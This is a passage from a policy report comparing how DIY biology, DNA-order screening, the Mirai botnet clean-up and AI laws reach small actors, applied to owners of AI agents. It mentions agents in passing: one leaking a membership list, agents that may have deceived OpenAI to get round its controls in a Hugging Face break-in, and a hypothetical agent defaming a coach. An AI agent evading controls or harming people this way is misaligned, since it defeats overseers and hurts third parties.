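Most do-it-yourself biology projects are simple. Amateurs extract DNA from strawberries, test whether the fish in a sushi restaurant is the species on the menu, or add a gene to harmless bacteria to make them glow. A kit for making glowing bacteria costs under $200. Amateurs tend to fail at anything much harder. In 2013, a group that had met at BioCurious, a community laboratory in California, raised about $484,000 online to make a plant that glowed in the dark. The group included trained biologists, but it gave up four years later without a plant bright enough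 to sell.

The best-known survey of do-it-yourself biologists, also from 2013, appears in *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The survey covered 359 people, according to the industry site SynBioBeta. Only 8 per cent worked exclusively at home, according to Vice, and most used a community laboratory, a university or a shared workshop. Almost a third had full-time jobs at research institutes.

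These figures make the lone amateur in a garage look rare, but a survey conducted through the movement's own networks will mostly miss people who work alone. Grushkin had also co-founded a community laboratory. Newer figures are scarce because the movement's directories list groups and projects rather than people, and nobody knows how many amateurs there are in 2026.

### A code of ethics before the laboratories

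In 2011 the network DIYbio.org held two congresses to draft a code of ethics. Delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met in London in May, and North American groups met in San Francisco in July, according to the *DIYbio Code of Ethics*. Kuiken recalls that the movement had only a handful of actual laboratories at the time.

Both codes call for openness, public education, safe practices and peaceful purposes. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) adds accountability and modesty, which it explains as "Know you don't know everything." The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) includes neither, but praises tinkering as a path to innovation. Each code's only guidance on safety is "Adopt safe practices." The codes set no penalties, and the movement has not formally revised either since 2011, according to its *Code of Ethics*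 page.

Community laboratories could enforce the codes to some extent, because a manager could refuse a project or exclude a member. From 2013, DIYbio.org also ran a free online service in which professional biosafety officers answered amateurs' questions. Eric Harness, who was in charge of safety at BioCurious, complained to KQED that people seemed to think amateurs did not care about safety.

In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, a Buffalo artist who kept harmless bacteria at home for his exhibitions, as a suspected bioterrorist. A few years later it took a friendlier approach to amateur biologists. Agents visited community laboratories, gave members a local contact, and in 2012 invited amateurs from several countries to a meeting in California. The bureau hoped they would report anything odd, though some European amateurs distrusted its outreach. The approach is cheap and probably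 useful, but it depends on a suspicious or careless person having colleagues who notice.

Amateur biologists may also have learned their good habits from professional science. In a law review essay, Ikemoto disputes the movement's image as a rebellion and argues that it serves the interests of institutional science. If many members trained or work in ordinary laboratories, they would have learned to handle bacteria safely before they read any code of conduct.

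### Who may edit a gene at home

American rules on genetic engineering mostly depend on who funds the work. Institutions that receive money for it from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must follow the agency's safety guidelines and have a committee review their experiments. In most of the country, hobbyists who take no federal money can legally modify harmless bacteria at home. One exception is Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has required permits since the 1970s regardless of who funds the work.

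A federal rule does require anyone who wants to keep a "select agent", one of several dozen especially dangerous germs and toxins, to register with the government. But the rule doesn't cover many germs that cause serious illness, including HIV and the hepatitis viruses.

In July 2026 the White House issued a broader policy on high-risk research. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that it would hold "researchers, institutions and funders" to account, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Hobbyists have no institution or funder to pass the rules on to them.

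Germany allows genetic engineering only in laboratories that have notified the authorities or hold a licence, depending on the risk, and a qualified person must be in charge. In January 2017, the federal consumer protection office warned buyers of genetic engineering kits that using one at home could bring a fine of up to €50,000, or up to three years in prison if modified organisms got out.

The German law also gives officials a reason to inspect kits. That spring, Bavarian inspectors tested kits from The Odin, an American company, and found disease-causing bacteria, some of them resistant to several antibiotics. The kits should have contained only a harmless laboratory strain. The EU's disease agency judged the risk to users low, and Germany banned further imports. A buyer who followed every instruction would still have grown the wrong bacteria, much as an OpenClaw owner could do everything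 right and still install a faulty version.

California has a much lighter rule. In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, The Odin's founder, injected himself with gene-editing material in front of an audience, and later worried that imitators would get hurt. A California law passed in 2019 lets companies sell gene-therapy kits only with a notice, on the website and the package, that the kit is not for self-administration. Buyers can ignore the notice without breaking the law, which addresses only the harm they might do to themselves.

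No study compares how many accidents amateurs have under these laws. Germany's fines probably deter some harmless hobbyists along with careless ones.

### The hose in the warehouse wall

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced building rules for the city of Reedley, California, saw a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people working in a laboratory. When health officials searched the building the following spring, they found nearly 1,000 mice and containers labelled with the names of at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV, malaria and hepatitis.

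The laboratory belonged to Prestige Biotech, a company that dealt in pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. It held dangerous material and there was little sign of anyone responsible for safety, so it resembled a careless small deployer more than a typical biology club does.

No federal agency had a duty to look for private laboratories of this kind. Prestige Biotech took no federal research money, so NIH's guidelines did not apply, and it had registered no select agents. A U.S. House committee found that local officials struggled for months to get help from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC eventually reported no sign of select agents. The committee said the CDC relied on the labels and refused to test the samples, although one freezer was marked "Ebola".

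In 2023, federal prosecutors charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, over the COVID-19 tests, not the germs. Zhu was still awaiting sentence in late 2026. A court delayed the sentencing in August to allow a motion for a new trial (ABC30, *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed*, 2026), and it was delayed again in October (KMJ, *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley*, 2026). State officials were due to remove the last material on 9 November (KMJ, *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today*, 2026), almost four years after Harper saw the hose.

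Early in 2026, federal agents found another illegal laboratory in a house near Las Vegas that investigators linked to Zhu. Zhu had been in custody since October 2023, but neither the arrest nor a congressional inquiry had led anyone to the laboratory sooner.

Border checks are a weak substitute for inspections. American border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it (Atanda, 2026, *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*).

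### Checking an order for DNA

Biologists can get a gene without having the organism it comes from. They send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. The company is well placed to prevent harm because it knows exactly what the customer wants before sending it.

Suppose a schoolteacher orders a gene that makes bacteria glow. The supplier confirms her identity, and its software finds no match between the sequence and those of listed pathogens and toxins, so the company ships the DNA. If the sequence did match, an employee would have to find out where she works and what she wants it for. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* found that recent guidance is consistent in recommending identity checks for every customer and questions about legitimacy only for those who order "sequences of concern".

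Screening DNA orders guards against customers who don't understand what a sequence does, as well as the terrorists most people worry about. A hobbyist who orders harmless genes has to do little more than prove their identity.

Screening of DNA orders was voluntary for years. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) recount in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly. Leading companies later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which sets common rules for its members, but other suppliers could stay out. By 2024 the major companies usually screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

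Even suppliers that screen may do it badly. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered genetic material of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. Nobody made a virus, and the suppliers broke no law. The researchers were experts testing the checks, so the result does not show how often an ordinary customer's dangerous order would get through, but it is good evidence against relying on a supplier's assurance alone.

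### The rules in late 2026

The American government first made screening a condition of research funding in April 2024. Anyone with federal life-science money had to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened (*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR, US health department), though suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which includes an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

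The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and still covers only those who take federal money. It is stricter in other ways. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software by trying to get dangerous orders past it. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats.

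| | Status | Suppliers that must screen | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Those selling to recipients of federal life-science funding | Recipients can lose funding for up to five years |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | All that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 per cent of a supplier's worldwide annual revenue |
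| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | None, because the guidance is voluntary | None |

In America, then, a supplier can still opt out of screening by giving up federally funded customers, and hobbyists and private companies may buy from it. NTI notes that firms with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Larger suppliers may well screen everyone, since running two systems is a nuisance. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US buys 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and think that a rule for the whole American market could also have an effect abroad, reducing the risk from about half of global orders.

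According to a Chinese newspaper report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but does not require them to.

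Some companies that a broader law would bind are pushing for it. In June 2026 the heads of several American DNA suppliers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that already pay for screening would like their competitors to pay for it too. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company selling DNA to American customers to screen orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, but Congress has not passed it.

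The EU's proposal has the widest reach of the three, but it is part of a much larger bill. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported that ministers were divided in June over a different part of the bill, which covers how long drug companies may keep their monopolies.

The UK government has said that easier access to synthetic DNA could cause a "small increase in biosecurity risk through accidental or deliberate misuse". By August 2026 ministers were considering legislation and were concerned about "careless researchers" as well as terrorists, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

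Even supporters of screening expect gaps. According to Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, the funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. The remaining suppliers would matter more to hostile customers than to careless ones, who have no reason to search for a lax supplier.

### Norms, difficulty or luck

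Amateur biologists have caused little documented harm. A few people have injected themselves with untested material, and some kit buyers received the wrong bacteria. Professional facilities have caused far more harm. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, worked above a laboratory that kept the virus at the University of Birmingham's medical school. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, leaked bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people.

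A blog post from the Royal Society of Biology argues that people often overstate the connection between biohackers' projects and biological weapons, and overlook biohackers' culture of responsibility. That culture probably prevents accidents in community laboratories, but it cannot explain why people who never joined one have also done little harm.

The difficulty of causing serious harm explains more of the amateurs' safety record. Most amateurs work with strains that biologists chose because they are harmless, so carelessly leaving a dish open may ruin an experiment but will not start an epidemic. The professional accidents fit this explanation because they happened where skilled people had dangerous germs. Access to those germs seems to matter more than whether the handler is an amateur.

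The company at Reedley had apparently obtained dangerous material and took little care with it, but caused no known outbreak. Luck may have played a part, but it was not the only reason, because several of the germs named on the labels, including HIV and the malaria parasite, do not spread easily from a spilled container.

### What sixteen quiet years can prove

A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If amateurs as a group cause *r* disasters a year on average, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). American community laboratories have been open for about sixteen years. The chance of a clean record over that time is 20 per cent if disasters happen on average once in ten years, 85 per cent if once in a hundred years, and 98 per cent if once in a thousand years.

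The record is therefore evidence against a rate of one disaster per decade, but it barely helps distinguish one per century from one per millennium. If each disaster killed a million people, those last two rates would mean 10,000 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

One can reply that people can study the steps that lead to a disaster as well as the record. Imagine 10,000 amateurs. Each year, one in 1,000 of them obtains a germ that spreads between people, one in ten of those keeps it alive, one in 100 of those lets it escape, and one escape in ten starts an outbreak. These invented figures give an average of one outbreak every 1,000 years. The earlier steps happen much more often, so they are easier to study. In this example, ten amateurs a year would obtain such a germ, which would leave about 160 cases to find after sixteen years.

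This reply is good only if someone is looking for those cases. The Reedley lab was discovered because of a hose, so the small number of known cases may partly reflect how few people search. Inspections would improve the evidence and prevent some accidents.

The steps can also get easier. If better tools made obtaining the germ and keeping it alive each ten times as common, the imagined outbreak would come once in ten years instead of once in 1,000, without any warning in the past record. The July 2026 progress report of the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) warns that new technology is giving more people the skills for high-risk research at low cost, which increases the risk of accidental misuse.

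### How far biology resembles agents

Rules tied to research funding miss private laboratories, and they would also miss small deployers of AI agents. Codes of ethics also fail to reach people outside the community. For example, an agent owner who never visits an OpenClaw forum will not read its security advice. Acting through suppliers is more promising. AI and hosting companies could check their customers, as DNA suppliers can.

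A benchtop synthesizer is in some ways like an open-weight model, because the supplier can't see the work done with it. The new American policy addresses this by building the check into the machine. Building a check into an open-weight model is harder because users can alter the files.

DNA suppliers can also recognise dangerous requests more easily, because they can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, though Mehta and Hopkins warn that such lists may soon become obsolete. An agent's harmful action often looks ordinary, like the calendar entry that leaked Ruth's membership list, so it would not be on a list of dangerous requests.

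Do-it-yourself biology and running an AI agent differ most in the skill and materials they require. A person who wants to work with a dangerous germ has to obtain it, keep it alive and practise techniques that take months to learn, often from someone who also teaches safety. Careless people tend to give up or fail along the way. A person running an AI agent can rely on the agent's skill and needs no materials beyond a computer and some passwords. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun sent it a few short messages, and the agent did the rest of the work.

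## Insecure home devices: the Mirai botnet and its clean-up

A home security camera takes even less skill to run than an AI agent. The owner plugs it in, connects it to the internet and forgets about it. In 2016, criminals used malware called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers that still had their factory passwords. The malware turned these devices into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines controlled remotely, which the criminals used to attack strangers. The criminals meant to do harm, but they depended on careless owners and, even more, on careless manufacturers.

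### How Mirai spread

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) reconstructs Mirai's growth from seven months of data. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten pairs from a list of 62 usernames and passwords, many of them the factory settings of particular brands. If a pair worked, a separate program installed Mirai, and the new device began searching too. This method succeeded because manufacturers had given whole product lines the same password and left remote login switched on.

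Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. It held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. These are estimates of how many devices were active at one time. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai traffic from 55 million internet addresses, but a home device's address changes often, so counting addresses would have greatly exaggerated the botnet's size.

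The November peak came from a new version that exploited a flaw in the remote-management system of some routers. Mirai's code had been public since September, and rival groups were adapting it. Changing the factory password did not protect routers against this version.

### Small contributions to large attacks

Mirai's operators mostly used it to knock websites and other services offline by flooding them with traffic. On 21 September 2016, an attack on the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. If 250,000 devices had taken part equally, each would have sent about 2.5 megabits per second, roughly as much as a video call.

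A month later, Mirai attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites by name, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services such as PlayStation and hit the other sites by accident. They recorded 15,194 attacks in five months, on targets that included a Liberian phone company and a Russian cooking blog.

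This was a correlated failure because devices in different countries had the same few weaknesses, so one operator could use all the devices at once. A single hijacked camera would probably have had little effect on Krebs's website.

The owners had little reason to notice the infection, since their cameras still worked. The researchers estimated that a device searching for others to infect typically sent less than 250 bytes per second. They consider this estimate too low, but that rate would be far too little to slow a home connection. The harm also fell on people far away. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5 per cent of the infected devices, while half the victims were in the United States. In the earlier formula, both the owner's own loss (*S*) and the share of other people's losses that came back to the owner (*k*) were close to zero.

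Many owners probably did not know that their camera had a password for remote logins, and on some models they could not change it, so it would be harsh to call those owners careless.

### Emails and quarantine

An internet service provider can find out which customer is using an IP address, contact that person and cut off the connection. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, found that almost 88 per cent of the IP addresses with Mirai infections belonged to consumer broadband networks. They then tested what a medium-sized European provider could do about its customers' infected devices.

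Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 of these customers to three groups. The provider emailed 40 of them with instructions for removing Mirai. It put another 40 in quarantine, where they could open only 41 approved websites, including webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Any other site led to a page with the same instructions. Customers could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done. The remaining 43 customers heard nothing for two weeks.

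After those two weeks, 92 per cent of the quarantined customers were free of Mirai, compared with 77 per cent of those who got an email and 74 per cent of those who heard nothing. Three quarantined customers still had an infected device, compared with nine who got an email and eleven who heard nothing. Half of the infections in the quarantined group were gone within 26 hours. This took 66 hours in the group that heard nothing and 74 hours in the email group, so the email had no visible effect.

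One reason is that many people never saw the email. Of the 16 recipients interviewed, only eight remembered receiving it and six had read it. People in quarantine could hardly miss the warning, but they often misunderstood it. About a third ran a virus scanner on their computer, which cannot remove malware from a camera. Still, 15 of the 40 people in quarantine told the provider that they had disconnected a device, compared with three of the 40 who got an email.

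The high rate in the group left alone is partly due to how Mirai worked. It stayed only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. The device still had the same weakness, though, so it should soon have been infected again. When the researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet, six were infected again within an hour. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only five showed signs of infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

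The provider also missed most infections. It acted on daily reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that alerts networks to hijacked machines. Those reports covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could detect by other means. Quarantine worked well for the customers the provider knew were infected.

A second study suggests email is more useful. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,688 customers of a European internet provider. Nobody had hijacked these customers' equipment, but attackers could use it to flood someone else with traffic, so fixing it would mostly protect other people.

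| Customers' problem | Fixed after quarantine | Fixed after an email | Fixed with no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected with Mirai (123 customers) | 92% | 77% | 74% |
| Open to abuse by attackers (1,688 customers) | 87% | 76% | Over half |

Email may have made no visible difference in the Mirai experiment because so many infections disappeared anyway, and groups of about 40 are too small to reveal a modest effect. The second study is larger but less rigorous, because the researchers did not assign customers to groups themselves. Who got a notice depended on the day of the week and on how much room the provider had in quarantine. Some equipment that seemed fixed may also have only gone offline. Still, quarantine had the best result in both studies, and the second suggests that many people will act on an email even when the danger is to someone else.

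That is much less likely when the sender has no customer records. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, tried to warn the owners of more than 44,000 websites with security flaws. They sent 35,832 reports, but only 2,064, or 5.8 per cent, arrived. Owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40 per cent of the time, so even if everyone who received one had read it, there would have been only about 830 repairs. After a month, three-quarters of the sites were still open to attack. Researchers who find an agent's control page on the open internet are in the same position, because they usually have an address but not the owner's name.

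### Ten networks and half the problem

Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, measured how many providers would have to act. They set up email addresses that nobody used and recorded which machines sent spam to them from 2005 to 2008. Most spam came from hijacked computers, so its origin was a fair guide to where those computers were. Ten providers accounted for about 30 per cent of the 138 million IP addresses that sent spam, and fifty accounted for over half.

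Those were home and office computers, and counting addresses is an imperfect way to count machines. But Mirai's cameras and routers were similarly concentrated. On the day of the Krebs attack, ten networks had 44 per cent of the infected devices and a hundred networks had 79 per cent.

Differences between providers suggest that they have some control over the problem. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD Study on Role of ISPs in Fighting Infected Machines* (2010), a summary of related work by van Eeten's team, reports tenfold differences in infected machines between providers in similar conditions. On average, large providers had fewer infected machines per customer than small ones. During the Mirai outbreak, Telefónica Colombia had more infected devices than any other network, but the number fell by 98.5 per cent in five months. Antonakakis and colleagues say this suggests the company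 may have acted, though they could not confirm it. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers remotely, and repaired them soon after the November attack with little effort from the owners.

Most providers had done much less. Van Eeten and colleagues describe one provider with over four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If only 1 per cent of its customers had an infected machine, over 40,000 people were affected.

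The reason is mostly money. A provider that quarantines customers pays for the system and the support calls, but the benefits go mainly to people on other networks. It may also lose customers. Of the 76 people interviewed after the Mirai clean-up, 17 said they were satisfied, but nine were dissatisfied or angry, including some who ran small businesses from home and lost income. In the second study, the provider's quarantine had room for only 100 customers at a time. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* therefore suggests that governments may have to make providers legally responsible, to some extent, for infected customers.

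### Rules for manufacturers

Lawmakers have mostly regulated manufacturers, who can remove a weakness before anyone buys the device. California passed the first such American law in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. It requires "reasonable" security features in connected devices. If people can log in to a device from outside the home, its manufacturer can comply by giving each unit its own password or by making the owner choose a new password before first use. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so a victim like Krebs could not sue under it.

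Britain's rules have applied since 29 April 2024. They ban passwords that are the same on every unit or easy to guess. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, but they can choose the period. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the most demanding of the three. It covers nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) mentions baby monitors, smartwatches and apps. Only part of the Act is in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*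 (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident. Organisations that look after open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop it.

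According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act's product security requirements apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products with secure default settings and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Wireless devices have had to meet more basic EU security requirements since August 2025.

There is little good evidence that these laws have made devices safer. A device with its own random password should resist Mirai's original method, so the bans have probably closed that route on new products. But attackers were already exploiting software flaws in November 2016, before any of the laws existed. In 2025 a botnet called Aisuru, also built largely from routers and cameras, carried out attacks of nearly 30 terabits per second, almost fifty times the size of the one on Krebs. Home connections have become much faster since 2016, so the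 larger attacks don't prove that devices are as insecure as before, but enough insecure ones remain to do great damage. A fairer test of the laws would compare infection rates among devices sold just before and just after each one took effect.

### Old cameras and foreign manufacturers

Product laws work slowly because people keep their devices for years. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same number of cameras every year, and each camera lasts eight years but gets updates for only the first five. Three-eighths of the cameras in use would then be too old for updates. Their owners might not know, since a camera without updates works as well as before.

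The Cyber Resilience Act only partly addresses this. *CRA reporting obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that manufacturers must report attacks even on products they no longer support, but have to deal with flaws only during the support period. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are mostly exempt from the other requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later. The authorities could therefore learn within a day that criminals are hijacking an old camera, but nobody would have to repair it.

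Many manufacturers are also outside the countries that make the rules. The Chinese companies Dahua, Huawei and ZTE were among the brands with the most infected devices that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify. The British and EU laws also bind importers and shops, so regulators can act against businesses within their jurisdiction, but a customer who orders a cheap camera from a foreign website may bypass both. And neither law can protect a British website from attacks by infected cameras sold in Colombia, unless manufacturers find it cheaper to make one secure model for every country.

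### Agents that can move

Millions of careless owners may depend on a few companies that can act, and the same seems true of AI agents. In February 2026, two providers hosted about 70 per cent of OpenClaw's exposed instances. Each could block outside access to an agent's control page and tell the customer how to secure it.

The study of equipment open to abuse is the better guide to how well this would work, because most exposed agents are at risk but not known to be hijacked. Restarting an agent also does not change its network settings, so fewer of these problems would go away on their own than in the Mirai experiment.

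An AI agent that is doing harm is much harder to recognise than a device infected with Mirai. Every message Mirai sent to search for new devices contained a number that should have been random but matched the address the message was going to. Antonakakis and colleagues expected to see about 86 such matches by chance and saw 116 billion. A careless agent has no such signature, and its harmful actions often look ordinary.

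An agent's owner can also copy it to another hosting company in minutes, whereas a router has to use its owner's broadband connection, and few people would change provider to keep an insecure camera online. Some agent owners would have a reason to move, since 16 per cent of the customers notified in *Tell Me You Fixed It* were unwilling to fix the problem because they did not want to change how they used their equipment. If the same share of agent owners moved to a less strict host, the two companies would still have almost 60 per cent of the exposed agents. Quarantine could therefore still work even if many owners moved, as long as most careless owners are too busy or too indifferent to look for another host.

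If owners move their agents to a computer at home, hosting companies can no longer act against them. The owners' broadband provider could still cut them off, but it would see mostly encrypted connections to ordinary services and would have little reason to suspect anything until a victim complained.

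## Which laws reach a small deployer

When an agent runs at home, its internet provider can hardly tell whether the owner is careful or careless, so a lot depends on the owner's legal duties. AI laws mostly bind large developers and businesses. A hobbyist whose agent hurts a stranger usually faces only older laws, such as negligence and defamation, which work badly when victims can't find the owner or the owner has little money.

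### Laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A home graphics card doing 100 trillion operations a second would take about 32,000 years to do that many. Most of the law's duties fall only on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

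This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries and known damage far below $1 billion. It would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

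The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The Act has the same two thresholds as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims cannot sue under the Act, although they keep any rights they have under other laws.

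California's legislature deliberately left out small companies to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Neither state's law imposes duties on someone who only runs a model. Ruth, the swimming-club secretary, might still benefit from a safer model, but a developer could comply with both laws without doing anything about leaked membership lists, because the leaks are too small for either law to cover.

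### Providers, deployers and private users in Europe

The EU's AI Act covers many more organisations. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models have extra duties. The Act also regulates "providers", who develop an AI system and supply it or start using it under their own name, and "deployers", who use one under their own authority.

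Most of the EU AI Act's duties for deployers apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Suppose a café uses an agent to rank job applicants. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations* explains that the café will have to follow the system's instructions for use. The café will also have to put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems and keep the logs for at least six months.

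Article 25 can turn a deployer into a provider, which has much heavier duties. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this happens to a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a general-purpose system a high-risk use. A café owner who told an OpenClaw agent to rank applicants could therefore take on duties meant for a software company, probably without realising it.

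These duties are not yet in force. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). One requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

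Article 2(10) of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The definition of a provider, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, has no such exception, so someone who builds an agent at home and runs it under their own name might count as a provider. It is unclear whether installing OpenClaw and editing its personality file counts as building a system.

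Free and open-source systems are also exempt unless they are high-risk, do something the Act bans, or fall under the transparency rules. This probably covers much of what OpenClaw's maintainers do, but an agent that writes to strangers may well lose the exemption because of the transparency rules.

### Colorado drops its small-business exemption

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some of its requirements, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026).

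No small business used the exemption. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026. In May, the state replaced it with a law that has no exemption for small businesses, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

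The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets new, lighter duties. A café would have to tell applicants that software helps choose among them, explain any rejection within 30 days, and offer a human review if commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and businesses usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

Light duties for every business make more sense here than heavy duties with an exemption for small ones, because a rejected applicant loses the job whatever the employer's size. But Colorado's law covers only people doing business in the state, and only decisions in seven areas, so it doesn't apply to a hobbyist's agent that deletes files or attacks a stranger online.

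### Ruth's agent defames a stranger

Suppose Ruth writes a personal blog about swimming pools and lets her AI agent publish posts without showing them to her. One post falsely claims that a coach she has never met stole fees from his club's members, and he loses work. The table shows how each law would apply if Ruth lived where it is in force.

| Law | Who has duties | Start date | Does it apply to Ruth? |
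|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The same group | January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | In stages until August 2028 | Probably not, if the blog is purely personal |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Businesses that supply or use software for important decisions about people | January 2027 | No |
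| California AB 316 | Anyone sued over AI they developed, modified or used | January 2026 | Yes, if the coach sues her |

In Europe, data-protection law may apply to Ruth even if the AI Act does not. It also exempts personal and household activity, but the EU's highest court interpreted that exemption narrowly in *Lindqvist* (2003). A Swedish church volunteer had put details about other people in her parish on a website, and the court held that this was not a household activity because anyone on the internet could read the page. Ruth's blog is also public, so her case looks very similar.

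### What the coach would have to prove

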